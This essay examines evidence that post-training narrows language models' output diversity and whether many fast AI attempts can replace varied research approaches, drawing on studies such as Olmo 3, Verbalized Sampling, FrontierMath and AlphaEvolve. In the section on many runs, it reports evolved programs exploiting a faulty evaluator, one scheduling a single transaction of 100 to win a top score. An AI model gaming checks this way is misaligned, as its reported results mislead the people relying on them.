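Preference training is the stage of post-training that uses judgements about which replies are better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar text even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. In 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had scored as equally correct, raters tended to find a reply more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. Some of this preference may be reasonable, because clear writing is often predictable.

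Leaving out a noise term, they write the reward for reply y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_base(y | x)

Here r_true is the reply's real quality, π_base is the probability the base model gives it, and α is the strength of the bias. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Training maximises this reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution gives each reply a probability proportional to

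π_base(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several replies are equally good, only the exponent γ changes their relative probabilities. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so the more common replies become even more common.

Suppose a base model tries three equally promising approaches to a problem 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, then γ is 4. Raising each probability to the fourth power and dividing by the sum of the results gives the probabilities after preference training, which are about 87, 11 and 2 per cent. Ten copies of the base model would have an 89 per cent chance of trying the rarest approach at least once, compared with 20 per cent for ten copies of the trained model.

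The rare approach hasn't disappeared, and in this simplified example a temperature of 4 would restore the original probabilities exactly. In practice, temperature applies to each token rather than to a whole approach, and high settings tend to produce incoherent text. Preference training can also make a rare approach more common if raters recognise that it is better. The bias matters most when raters can't judge this, as often happens with a new research idea.

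### Simulated people with and without preference training

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested whether preference training makes simulated people more alike. It compared five pairs of open models with seven billion weights each. In most pairs, both models could follow instructions, but one had extra preference training based on judgements from people or another AI model.

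In one task, each simulated person twice named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words. Repeating the question separates real differences between people from random variation. If half of a group always links jealousy with green and the other half always links it with red, the members think differently. If everyone picks green or red at random each time, the group's answers are just as varied, but its members all think alike.

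Murthy and colleagues scored how far the variation between people differed from the variation within each person. Real people scored 15.82, and no model reached that. Preference training lowered the score by about 0.5 on average, which appears to be a small part of the gap between models and people.

The other task used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The researchers used the answers to estimate the probability that a group held more than one concept of a word. This probability was 0.43 for people judging animals and 0.69 for people judging American politicians. Most models were well below these figures, although a few without preference training reached them. Preference training lowered the estimate by about 0.08. Two simulated people disagreed at least as often as two real people, but their disagreements rarely formed consistent patterns. Much of the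 variation was therefore probably noise.

The study also tested personas that described a person's race, gender, home town, age and job against prompts that began with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, either intact or with its words shuffled. Both kinds of sentence increased diversity more than the personas did. A persona that produces more variety than an empty prompt may therefore be acting partly as a random disturbance.

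These results show a modest effect of preference training, but they don't measure how much variety a base model has. The only base model in the study, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of both sets of results.

### One base model and three kinds of training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made that comparison with Olmo 3, a model with seven billion weights whose developers released versions from every stage of training. Three sets of models start from the same base:

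- The Think models learned to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers from two other reasoning models. They then had preference training, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.
- The Instruct models began from the Think model's imitation stage, learned from examples with a wider range of sources, and then went through the same two later stages.
- The RL-Zero models had only reinforcement learning.

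The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

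Typicality bias can't be the main cause in the Think models, which lost most of their variety before preference training began. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises a study by Liu in which imitation preserved variety and preference training reduced it. Karouzos and colleagues think the difference depends on the range of examples, since a model that imitates two similar teachers learns a narrow set of habits. A small amount of material can produce such habits. The 2026 paper also describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

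The Olmo models' answers became more alike in meaning even when their wording became more varied. On a story-writing task, the Think model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone reading a few of its stories might think the model had become more inventive.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they compared only correct answers. Less than a tenth remained on one programming test, so the loss there came mainly from the model making fewer errors. Between 57 and 64 per cent remained on mathematics, and 83 per cent remained on instructions with strict formatting rules.

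Variety among correct answers can be useful. Two versions of Olmo each got about 49 per cent of algebra problems right, but one had twice as much variety among its correct answers. Voting raised that version's accuracy by 15 points and the other's by 7. The two versions also had different training, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

This is the most direct evidence that post-training reduces variety, because the models share a base. But the researchers measured only the final answers, not the reasoning behind them. Two copies could reach the same answer through different reasoning, and for research that reasoning may matter more than the answer.

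### "Time is a river"

The best-known evidence that post-trained models repeat themselves comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The paper collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. It used embeddings to score how similar the answers were. Answers to unrelated requests usually score between 0.1 and 0.2, but in 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

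Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a metaphor about time, the models usually compared time to a river and less often to a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* repeated the request for a metaphor about time with 15 other models. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the new answers and in 90.2 per cent of a set that Jiang and colleagues had shared. The river's dominance is therefore well established, but there were also many rarer comparisons, such as a glacier, a pickpocket and a calligrapher. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics in the new study, so it is not a typical example.

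The critique's stronger objection to the similarity scores is that two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs score above 0.8. Pairs of the answers Jiang and colleagues collected scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real, but less than the raw scores suggest.

Neither study reliably compares models with people. The river is an old metaphor, and if most people would also choose it, the models may have learned a cliché from people instead of losing human variety. Jiang and colleagues also didn't compare models before and after post-training. Their work is good evidence that copies of a model repeat one another and that switching to another model may not help much, but it doesn't identify the cause.

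### Recovering variety without changing the weights

Zhang and colleagues propose recovering some of the variety by changing the request, a method they call Verbalized Sampling. A user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. If a model gives the most typical reply to every request, it answers a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but its reply to a request for a range of jokes should contain several different ones.

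In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling made answers between 1.6 and 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. Another test used a model with 70 billion weights at different stages of post-training. On a poetry task, the base model scored 45.4 per cent for diversity. After preference training, the model scored 10.8 per cent when asked directly and about 30 per cent with Verbalized Sampling. Both methods used the same trained weights, so much of the variety must still have been available.

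The new answers differed in plot, not just wording. When asked directly for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", the model wrote three in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote one about an email from a friend who is moving away, one about the last star going out, and one about music that stops in the middle of a dance.

Stating the probabilities may matter less than asking for several answers at once. When people rated the diversity of jokes from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and Verbalized Sampling scored 3.01. For poems, Verbalized Sampling had a clearer advantage over a plain list, scoring 2.39 compared with 2.07.

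An independent test in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) produced less favourable results. It used questions with many valid answers to compare the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with one that simply asked for all the answers. Over 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities with the simple prompt and 77.6 per cent with Verbalized Sampling. A small Llama model covered 92.4 and 89.3 per cent respectively. These results support asking for many answers together, as Deng and colleagues did with their lists of ten titles, but do not show that the prompt needs to ask for probabilities.

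*The Price of Format* (2025) reports that removing the formatting that marks a text as a chat generally makes a model's answers more diverse. Post-training may therefore have tied some typical answers to the chat format without removing the alternatives.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* tested whether rewording a request changes the ideas in the answers. One prompt told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery that avoids clichés. Another assigned no persona and told the model to consider what most language models would write, then do something different. A second model sorted the answers by their main idea. Among the answers it could sort, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent under the most effective prompts.

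The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet and to 3.97 with the instruction to be different, but neither increase was statistically significant. The poet produced the widest spread of embeddings, so here again a persona changed the measured similarity of texts more clearly than it changed the number of ideas, and a direct instruction did about as well.

These methods recover different answers when a task has many acceptable answers, such as a joke or the name of an American state. There is less evidence that they do so for hard problems. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions by each method, then trained smaller models on them. These averaged 30.6 per cent on mathematics tests after training on questions from direct requests, 34.3 per cent with plain lists and 36.1 per cent with Verbalized Sampling. The questions probably differed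 in more than their wording, since paraphrases would have taught the models little. But inventing many exercises is easier than finding several ways to solve one hard problem.

### What models state compared with web search

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compare the diversity of models' factual knowledge with a baseline that is not another model. They asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 different ways, split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. Their diversity score is an effective number of claims, calculated from the entropy of these groups, so a model that made 1,000 different claims equally often would score 1,000.

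Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen. The newer models had post-training too, so post-training doesn't have to make each generation narrower than the last. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Medium-sized models scored about 910 on average, small models 219 points higher, and large models 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more and therefore repeat the same claims about a topic.

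All the models made less varied claims than the top 40 Google results for each topic. The best model, GPT-5, scored 2,621 on average, compared with at least 3,110 for the search results. Letting models read search results as they answered raised their scores by an average of 657 points.

The web pages had many authors, so they are a useful comparison for one model's range of knowledge. But the measure counts false claims as well as true ones, and a wide range of facts isn't the same as a wide range of research methods. The study also included no base models, so it leaves open whether the model didn't know a missing claim or knew it and didn't mention it.

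### Three explanations for the missing variety

The model may never have learned the variety. The gap between models and web search fits this explanation, as does the improvement when models could read the search results. This explanation is also likely for knowledge that people rarely write down, such as why a researcher abandoned an experiment. But it can't explain the whole loss in Olmo 3, because the base model gave more varied answers than its post-trained versions.

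Alternatively, the model may have learned the variety but seldom use it unless a prompt calls for it. The success of list requests and plain text supports this explanation, as does the finding that ordinary personas widened GPT-4o's range of fitness products. This is the most hopeful explanation for people who want to use personas, but its best evidence comes from tasks where different answers are easy to produce.

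The remaining possibility is that the model learned the variety and post-training removed it. The Olmo comparison shows that post-training can greatly reduce variety. Training a model to play characters doesn't necessarily prevent this, since some populations became narrower after role-play training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, but the only such change they tested was stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. In the poetry experiment, Verbalized Sampling, another such change, kept about two thirds of a different base model's diversity.

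Whether training suppresses variety or removes it is partly a matter of degree. In the formula for preference training, any reply that the base model might give keeps a probability above zero. If training reduces the chance of a useful approach from 20 to 2 per cent, a team can make up for it with more attempts or a better prompt, but if the chance falls to one in a billion, the approach is lost for practical purposes.

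Further training can bring variety back. Olmo's developers made the Instruct model by training the narrow Think model further on broader examples, and it regained a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity. The earlier training may have suppressed this variety without removing it from the weights, or the model may have learned it again from the new examples.

### A comparison on hard research problems

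If post-training removes useful approaches, a base model given enough attempts should solve problems that its post-trained version can't. Karouzos and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that base models overtook versions trained by reinforcement learning when both had many attempts at reasoning problems.

Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, while its post-trained version solves six of them almost every time and the other four never. The post-trained version does far better with one attempt per problem, but after 200 attempts at each, the base model will probably have solved nine or ten. *PRISM* (2026) describes the same risk, that post-trained models tend to return to the same lines of reasoning over repeated attempts and miss rare but better ones.

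A test for research would use hard problems whose solutions weren't in the training data and a verifier that checks the whole solution, because a base model might reach a correct number by luck. Researchers would give the same number of attempts to the base model, to the post-trained model with an ordinary prompt, and to the post-trained model with personas or requests for several approaches. They would record which problems each solved and by what method.

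If the base model finds valid approaches that the post-trained model finds with personas but not with an ordinary prompt, the variety is present but hard to elicit. If personas and other prompts still fail to produce those approaches after a very large number of attempts, post-training has probably removed them. If no version finds an approach that human researchers found, the model may never have learned it, or the problem may have been too hard for a model of that strength.

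Base models would be at a disadvantage in long projects because they are poor at following instructions and using tools. A model like RL-Zero could help separate this weakness from a lack of ideas, since it had some training in solving problems but kept nearly all of the base model's diversity. It was still much less reliable than the fully trained versions, scoring 50 to 61 per cent on school mathematics compared with 93 per cent for Think. The fairest tasks would therefore be short but difficult, such as proposing the key step of a proof, which a base model could attempt without running a project for several days.

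## Whether fast repeated trials can replace variety

A scientific community needs people working on different approaches partly because each approach takes years to test. If a problem has ten promising approaches that each take three years, ten researchers could test them all in three years, but one researcher would need thirty. Someone who has spent three years on a method may also be reluctant to give it up. The community therefore needs members who prefer different approaches from the start.

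The best reason to think that speed can replace variety is that one copy of a language model could try each approach in turn, without needing colleagues who disagree with it. If each test took eight hours, it could try ten approaches in less than four days. By the fifth, it would still have its notes on why the first one failed, whereas people often leave failed experiments unpublished. It would also have no meetings to hold and nobody else's work to duplicate. This argument doesn't depend on the model simulating personas.

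*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* points out that disagreements in varied human teams cause misunderstandings and personal tension, and argues that teams of different AI models would avoid most of these problems. If so, not having to coordinate gives a fast worker on its own less of an advantage over a varied team of models than over a varied team of people.

A single worker can try ten approaches in turn and save the labour of nine other people, but it has to think of all ten itself. It will miss any approach that only one of the others would have thought of. Whether repeated trials can make up for this depends on what each trial can use from earlier ones. Independent attempts use nothing, a worker that revises its attempt after feedback uses the latest result, and a search with a memory can return to any past attempt.

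### Repeated attempts without feedback

Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving any problem in a large set on a single attempt. After 100 independent attempts at each problem, it will have solved about 87 per cent of them (1 − 0.98^100). Suppose another model has a 4 per cent chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average on a single attempt is also 2 per cent, so both models would score about the same on a test with one attempt per problem. But after 100 attempts at each problem, the second model will have solved only about 49 per cent, and more attempts can't raise that above 50 per cent.

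If a second model also has no chance on half the problems, but its gaps are independent of the first model's, only a quarter of the problems are impossible for both. This raises the ceiling to 75 per cent. The table shows the share solved when the two models divide the attempts equally.

| Attempts per problem | 2% chance on every problem | 4% on half, zero on half | Two models with independent gaps |
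|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 18% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The second model makes almost no difference with ten attempts but raises the share solved by half with a thousand. In this example, more attempts make variety more valuable, because the problems still unsolved after many attempts are mostly ones the first model can't solve. Personas would help in the same way only if they gave the model some chance on problems where it previously had none.

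Real models behave somewhat like the one with gaps. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reported 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 290 difficult mathematics problems. One run solved 29 per cent on average, and each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before:

| Runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

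Epoch AI, a research organisation, then picked ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each, without success. It estimated that GPT-5 would never pass 50 per cent, but it couldn't rule out very small chances of success. If a problem needs ten steps and a model has an even chance of getting each one right, it would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem at least once.

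Other models added less than the partner in the example. ChatGPT Agent, another OpenAI system, solved 49 per cent of the problems in 16 runs. If its failures had been independent of GPT-5's, the two would have covered about 72 per cent. All the runs that Epoch had collected, from several companies' models, covered only 57 per cent. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system did, probably because it was the only one that could search the web. The new information extended its range, which a new persona would not have done. These ceilings are for models from 2025, and newer models may have much higher ones.

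### Revising after feedback

Independent copies can't pass the ceiling because no attempt affects another. In serial trials, each result enters the context of the next attempt and can change that attempt's chance of success.

Suppose a software library renamed a function after a model's training data ended. Every copy of the model calls the function by its old name, so a thousand independent attempts all fail. If the error message gives the new name, a copy that reads it will probably succeed on its second attempt, because the new name was all it lacked.

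A failed attempt helps more when it comes with more information. Someone trying to guess a number from 1 to 1,000 needs about 500 guesses on average if the only reply is "wrong". If the reply is "too high" or "too low", ten guesses are always enough. Ten people who each guess once at the same time could only narrow the range to about 90 numbers, because none of them can use the others' replies. So when feedback is informative, one worker making ten attempts in a row can do better than ten workers making one attempt each, however differently the ten think.

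In research, a failure often reveals much less about what to try next. When a drug has no effect on a tumour, the result doesn't show which of a thousand other molecules to test. A worker that accepts only changes that raise its score can also get stuck short of the best solution, as Hong and Page's agents do.

Feedback is least useful for correcting an assumption that the worker never questions. If a copy of the model had ruled out bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers, it would respond to a failed treatment by trying another that didn't target bacteria.

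Revision also needs a result from outside the model. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of a model revise their Fermi estimates using only one another's answers, the copies' shared error hardly changed.

### Search with a memory of past attempts

A worker that always revises its latest attempt can't easily return to an earlier one. Some of the best-known discoveries by language models came from systems that store many past attempts and choose which to develop.

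*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, FunSearch. It pairs a language model that writes programs with an evaluator that scores them. It improved on the best known results for some established problems, including one about cap sets, which are collections of points with no three in a line.

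Google DeepMind (2025) announced a successor, AlphaEvolve, which it had used to make Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described further uses in physics and electricity grids. Google made the system generally available in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how AlphaEvolve works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve draws earlier programs from its database, shows them to a language model and asks for a change. The evaluator runs and scores the new program, and the best correct programs are added to the database for later attempts to build on.

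AlphaEvolve uses two older techniques to keep a varied set of programs, not just the one with the highest score. *RankEvolve* (2026), which uses a similar system to improve search engines' ranking methods, warns that a search that kept only the top scorer would quickly stagnate. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that Google has published few details of how AlphaEvolve combines the two techniques.

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes one technique, MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates into a grid by chosen features and keeps the best candidate in each cell. In *RankEvolve*, the features are a program's length and how much its text differs from that of the other programs. A new program enters its cell if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring program. A short program that scores 60 can survive alongside a long one that scores 90 because they are in different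 cells, and a later change might raise the short program's score to 95. Mouret and Clune reported that, in preliminary experiments, a search that keeps this variety also tends to find a better overall winner.

The other technique divides the programs into "islands", separate populations that develop independently and occasionally exchange their best members. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source system, tested both techniques by changing or removing them. The system needed MAP-Elites to surpass AlphaEvolve's results. Exchanges between islands were also important, but too many made the results worse because the programs became too similar.

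These systems are good evidence that fast trials work better with some variety, but the variety is among the stored programs, which can all come from the same model. A team of identical copies might therefore not need different ways of thinking if something outside the copies stops their best early idea from displacing all the others. A grid that reserves a place for short programs does this without assigning any copy a persona.

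Some problems may not need a varied population of programs. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports breaking ten records for fitting circles into a given space, for a total of $28. Its system is a single script that keeps one champion program and makes one request to a language model per step, with no separately evolving populations and no evolutionary database. However, the first champion already tried many different starting arrangements of the circles, so the search did have some variety.

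### Many short runs or a few long ones

Anyone with a fixed budget for this kind of search has to choose between starting new runs and continuing existing ones. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared three search methods on five tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. They ran each method 40 times on each task, for 200 steps each time, then calculated how well it would have done with fewer runs or fewer steps.

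The best way to divide a fixed budget between more runs and longer runs depended on both the method and the task. With a tenth of the full budget, one method did best at scheduling work for language-model servers with 4 runs of 196 steps, while another did best with 36 runs of 22 steps. On a task that involved scheduling transactions, a third method gained nothing after 40 steps, so it was better to start again. All the runs used the same model, but chance alone made them different enough that starting a new run helped more than extending an old one.

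Some of these differences were tiny. On the first task, the method that favoured long runs scored 26.254 with one run and 26.256 with forty. But too few runs could also be misleading about which method was best. On a task about sending data cheaply between computing centres, one method ranked last with one run but first with forty.

More runs also uncovered a fault in an evaluator. The highest score for scheduling transactions was more than four times any earlier result, but it came from a program that scheduled only one of 100 transactions. The evaluator did not check that the schedule was complete. Two of the forty runs using the same method exploited this fault, and another method's best program dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in one part of the test.

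*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes similar problems. Some programs returned an unexpected type of data, which the evaluator wrongly gave a high score. Others scored gradually higher by chance, without real progress. The experts spent months working out how to specify their goals so that the system produced valid solutions. A check that runs in a second may therefore have taken months to write, which reduces the advantage of fast trials on a new problem.

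### Repeated attempts at open problems

Proof checkers are much harder to fool. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in the proof checker Lean. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

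Epoch then made many more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. The number of conjectures solved rose from two to five. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave the full record:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
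| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Longer attempts probably contributed at least as much to the increase as additional ones. Astra solved conjectures 74 and 126 every time, so repeating those attempts added nothing. The other three conjectures that it solved each cost more than the original limit of $300. One of the two solutions to conjecture 1 came from the first run, where a pricing error had let the model spend more than Epoch intended, and Epoch left that solution out of the official score. An agent working on a proof can test ideas and correct errors as it goes, so a longer attempt also contains more serial trials.

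The record also resembles the model with gaps more than the one with an equal chance on every problem. Across the table, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7 per cent. If every conjecture had offered that chance, the 172 attempts at the 56 unsolved conjectures would have produced about a dozen solutions. They produced none, but those conjectures may still have been solvable. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance, all 172 would still fail about 18 per cent of the time.

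Earlier results were similarly uneven. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported on a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems in early 2026. The success rate was one to two per cent, and the successes were concentrated among the easier problems.

The additional attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. At least five of those 17 must have been among the 56 that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve, so other people or systems solved some problems that Astra hadn't, though Astra might also have solved them with more attempts or larger budgets.

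The repeated solutions also provide some evidence about variety. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of conjecture 74 contained three distinct arguments, as did the four proofs of conjecture 126. The two disproofs of conjecture 1 were essentially the same. Separate attempts by one model can therefore reach the same result by different arguments, although the changes in set-up may have helped. The different arguments appeared on the two conjectures that every attempt solved, so they did not raise the number of conjectures solved.

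### How many workers can be useful at once

Even with unlimited copies, some research has to happen in sequence. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times.

In his model, progress depends on the scarcer of two things. One is the amount of research effort available, R. The other is the amount that people can put to use at once with their current methods for dividing, coordinating and combining work, P, which he calls "parallelization technology". In symbols:

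effective research = min(R, P)

If current methods can use the work of at most 1,000 agents, 9,000 more add nothing until the methods improve. Besides the difficulty of dividing and combining the work, Trammell points to serial depth, where some computations and experiments must wait for the results of others. Greater variety could help agents avoid duplicate plans, but it can't make an experiment finish sooner.

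The long-run effect depends on how quickly P grows. If P keeps pace with the number of automated researchers, it doesn't hold progress back. If P grows more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but less sharply. If P grows slowly enough, automation may speed up progress without causing runaway acceleration. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which of these is likely. He suggests giving ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem to see when additional agents start to duplicate work.

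Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) treats the same difficulty as a gradual penalty instead of a ceiling. It writes the rate of progress in AI software as

rate of progress = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

where S is the current level of the software, a is a constant, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. The exponent λ is the "stepping on toes" parameter for work done in parallel. Research effort itself combines thinking, L, with computing power for experiments, C:

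R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α)

Here b and c are constants, and α measures how much thinking contributes. If C stays fixed and α is below 1, twice as much thinking produces less than twice as much research effort.

Forethought considers an AI company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but Forethought's middle estimate is that software progress would be only 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. These estimates rely on surveys of a few researchers and a good deal of guesswork.

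The stepping-on-toes penalty expresses the serial argument mathematically. If λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, as Toby Ord estimates for teams of agents, 30 copies contribute as much as 5 to 11 workers who don't interfere with one another. A single worker that thinks 30 times as fast avoids this penalty, and would do the work of 30 if its experiments also ran 30 times as fast. But if computing power for experiments is fixed, it will soon be waiting for results.

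### Temporary diversity

A fast worker also has to decide when to abandon an approach. Suppose that method A works 50 per cent of the time and method B works 60 per cent, but nobody knows this yet. After ten trials of each, B will have done worse than A about a quarter of the time. A worker that then drops B will never discover the mistake, however fast it works. A hundred copies that all see the same results and drop B won't discover it either.

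If each copy instead runs its own ten trials of each method before any of them share results, about a quarter will be misled. But the combined record of 1,000 trials per method will almost certainly favour B. All the copies can then adopt B, so the disagreement needs to last only until there is enough evidence.

Philosophers of science, including Kevin Zollman in a 2010 paper, call this transient diversity. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* draws on his work, and on simulations by David Lazer and Allan Friedman, to argue that closely connected groups with similar methods tend to commit to whichever approach looks good first. The example is encouraging for teams of copies because waiting to share results was enough to keep both methods in use, even though all hundred copies were identical. But waiting would not have helped if none of them had thought of method B.

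O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, simulated what happens when many scientists take advice from the same AI system. Each of the 100 simulated scientists has 20 yes-or-no choices, which represent beliefs, tools and methods. The value of each choice depends on five of the others. This makes the landscape of possible solutions "rugged", meaning that it has many solutions that no single change can improve but several changes at once could.

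In each round, a scientist may copy a more successful neighbour, ask the AI for advice or change one choice at random. The simplest AI copies four of a leading scientist's choices and gives them to whoever asks. A personalised AI tries all 16 combinations of those four choices and recommends the one that works best with the asking scientist's other 16 choices.

In the version where scientists used the AI instead of copying a neighbour, those with the shared AI improved quickly but then settled on a poorer solution. Their choices also became similar faster than those of scientists without AI. The personalised AI gave the best results when scientists took a quarter of their opportunities to consult it. When they took three quarters, they too settled early. At that higher rate, the best community was one where only half the scientists had the AI, because the others kept exploring while everyone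 could still copy good solutions.

The AI in the simulation advises scientists and doesn't do the research, so the simulation isn't a direct model of a team of copies. Asking for advice also uses up a turn, even when the scientist rejects the advice, so some of the harm came from having less time to explore. That would matter less to a worker that can get advice in seconds. On a more rugged landscape, frequent use of the personalised AI helped. The results are better evidence about the danger of everyone copying the same early success than about how often researchers should use AI.

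A fast worker could try to create temporary diversity alone by starting again from somewhere else when it gets stuck. In a simulation, it could do this thousands of times from random points. A language model's new starts are less random. Deng and colleagues found that ten copies of GPT-5.6 Sol began with almost the same fitness product. Restarting such a model a thousand times may mostly repeat a few openings unless something in the context changes where it begins, such as a record of past attempts, a starting direction or a persona.

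### When speed can take the place of variety

Fast thinking helps most when thinking takes up most of each trial. Suppose a person needs 100 hours to plan and analyse one experiment, and a model does the same work 30 times as fast. The speedup for the whole trial depends on how long the experiment itself takes to run.

| Length of experiment | Person's trial | Model's trial | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
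| 1 minute | 100 hours | 3.4 hours | 30 times |
| 10 hours | 110 hours | 13.3 hours | 8 times |
| 1,000 hours | 1,100 hours | 1,003 hours | 1.1 times |

In tasks such as checking a short proof or packing circles, a wrong approach wastes a few hours, so the worker can try many approaches and needn't choose well between them. If the verifier is also reliable and shows where an attempt went wrong, a single model may get most of the benefit of a varied team by trying approaches in turn. It still needs a way to find approaches it wouldn't normally consider, especially after many failures.

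Plant breeding is more like the last row. A breeder with one harvest a year gets ten serial trials in a decade, no matter how quickly anyone analyses the results. The only way to test more ideas is to plant more plots at once, and plots that all test the same idea mostly just make the answer more precise. Speed can't replace variety here, because the breeder has to choose a varied set of ideas before getting any feedback on them.

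Speed is also a poor substitute for variety when the worker must judge which failing approaches to abandon. Suppose an approach needs twenty unsuccessful experiments before the first good result, and a model usually gives up after ten. Every copy will abandon it, even if each experiment takes only a minute. A human community might include one person stubborn enough to continue. In Anthropic's April experiment, the team whose copies were not assigned directions soon converged on a few kinds of method, although it could score its attempts as often as it liked.

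The people running the copies could tell some of them to stay with an approach for fifty experiments. If each experiment took a minute, they could apply that rule to every approach on the list without knowing which one was worth it. But at six weeks per experiment, fifty attempts at a single approach would take almost six years, so somebody would have to decide which failing approach to keep. If copies of one model make that decision, they may all drop the same one.
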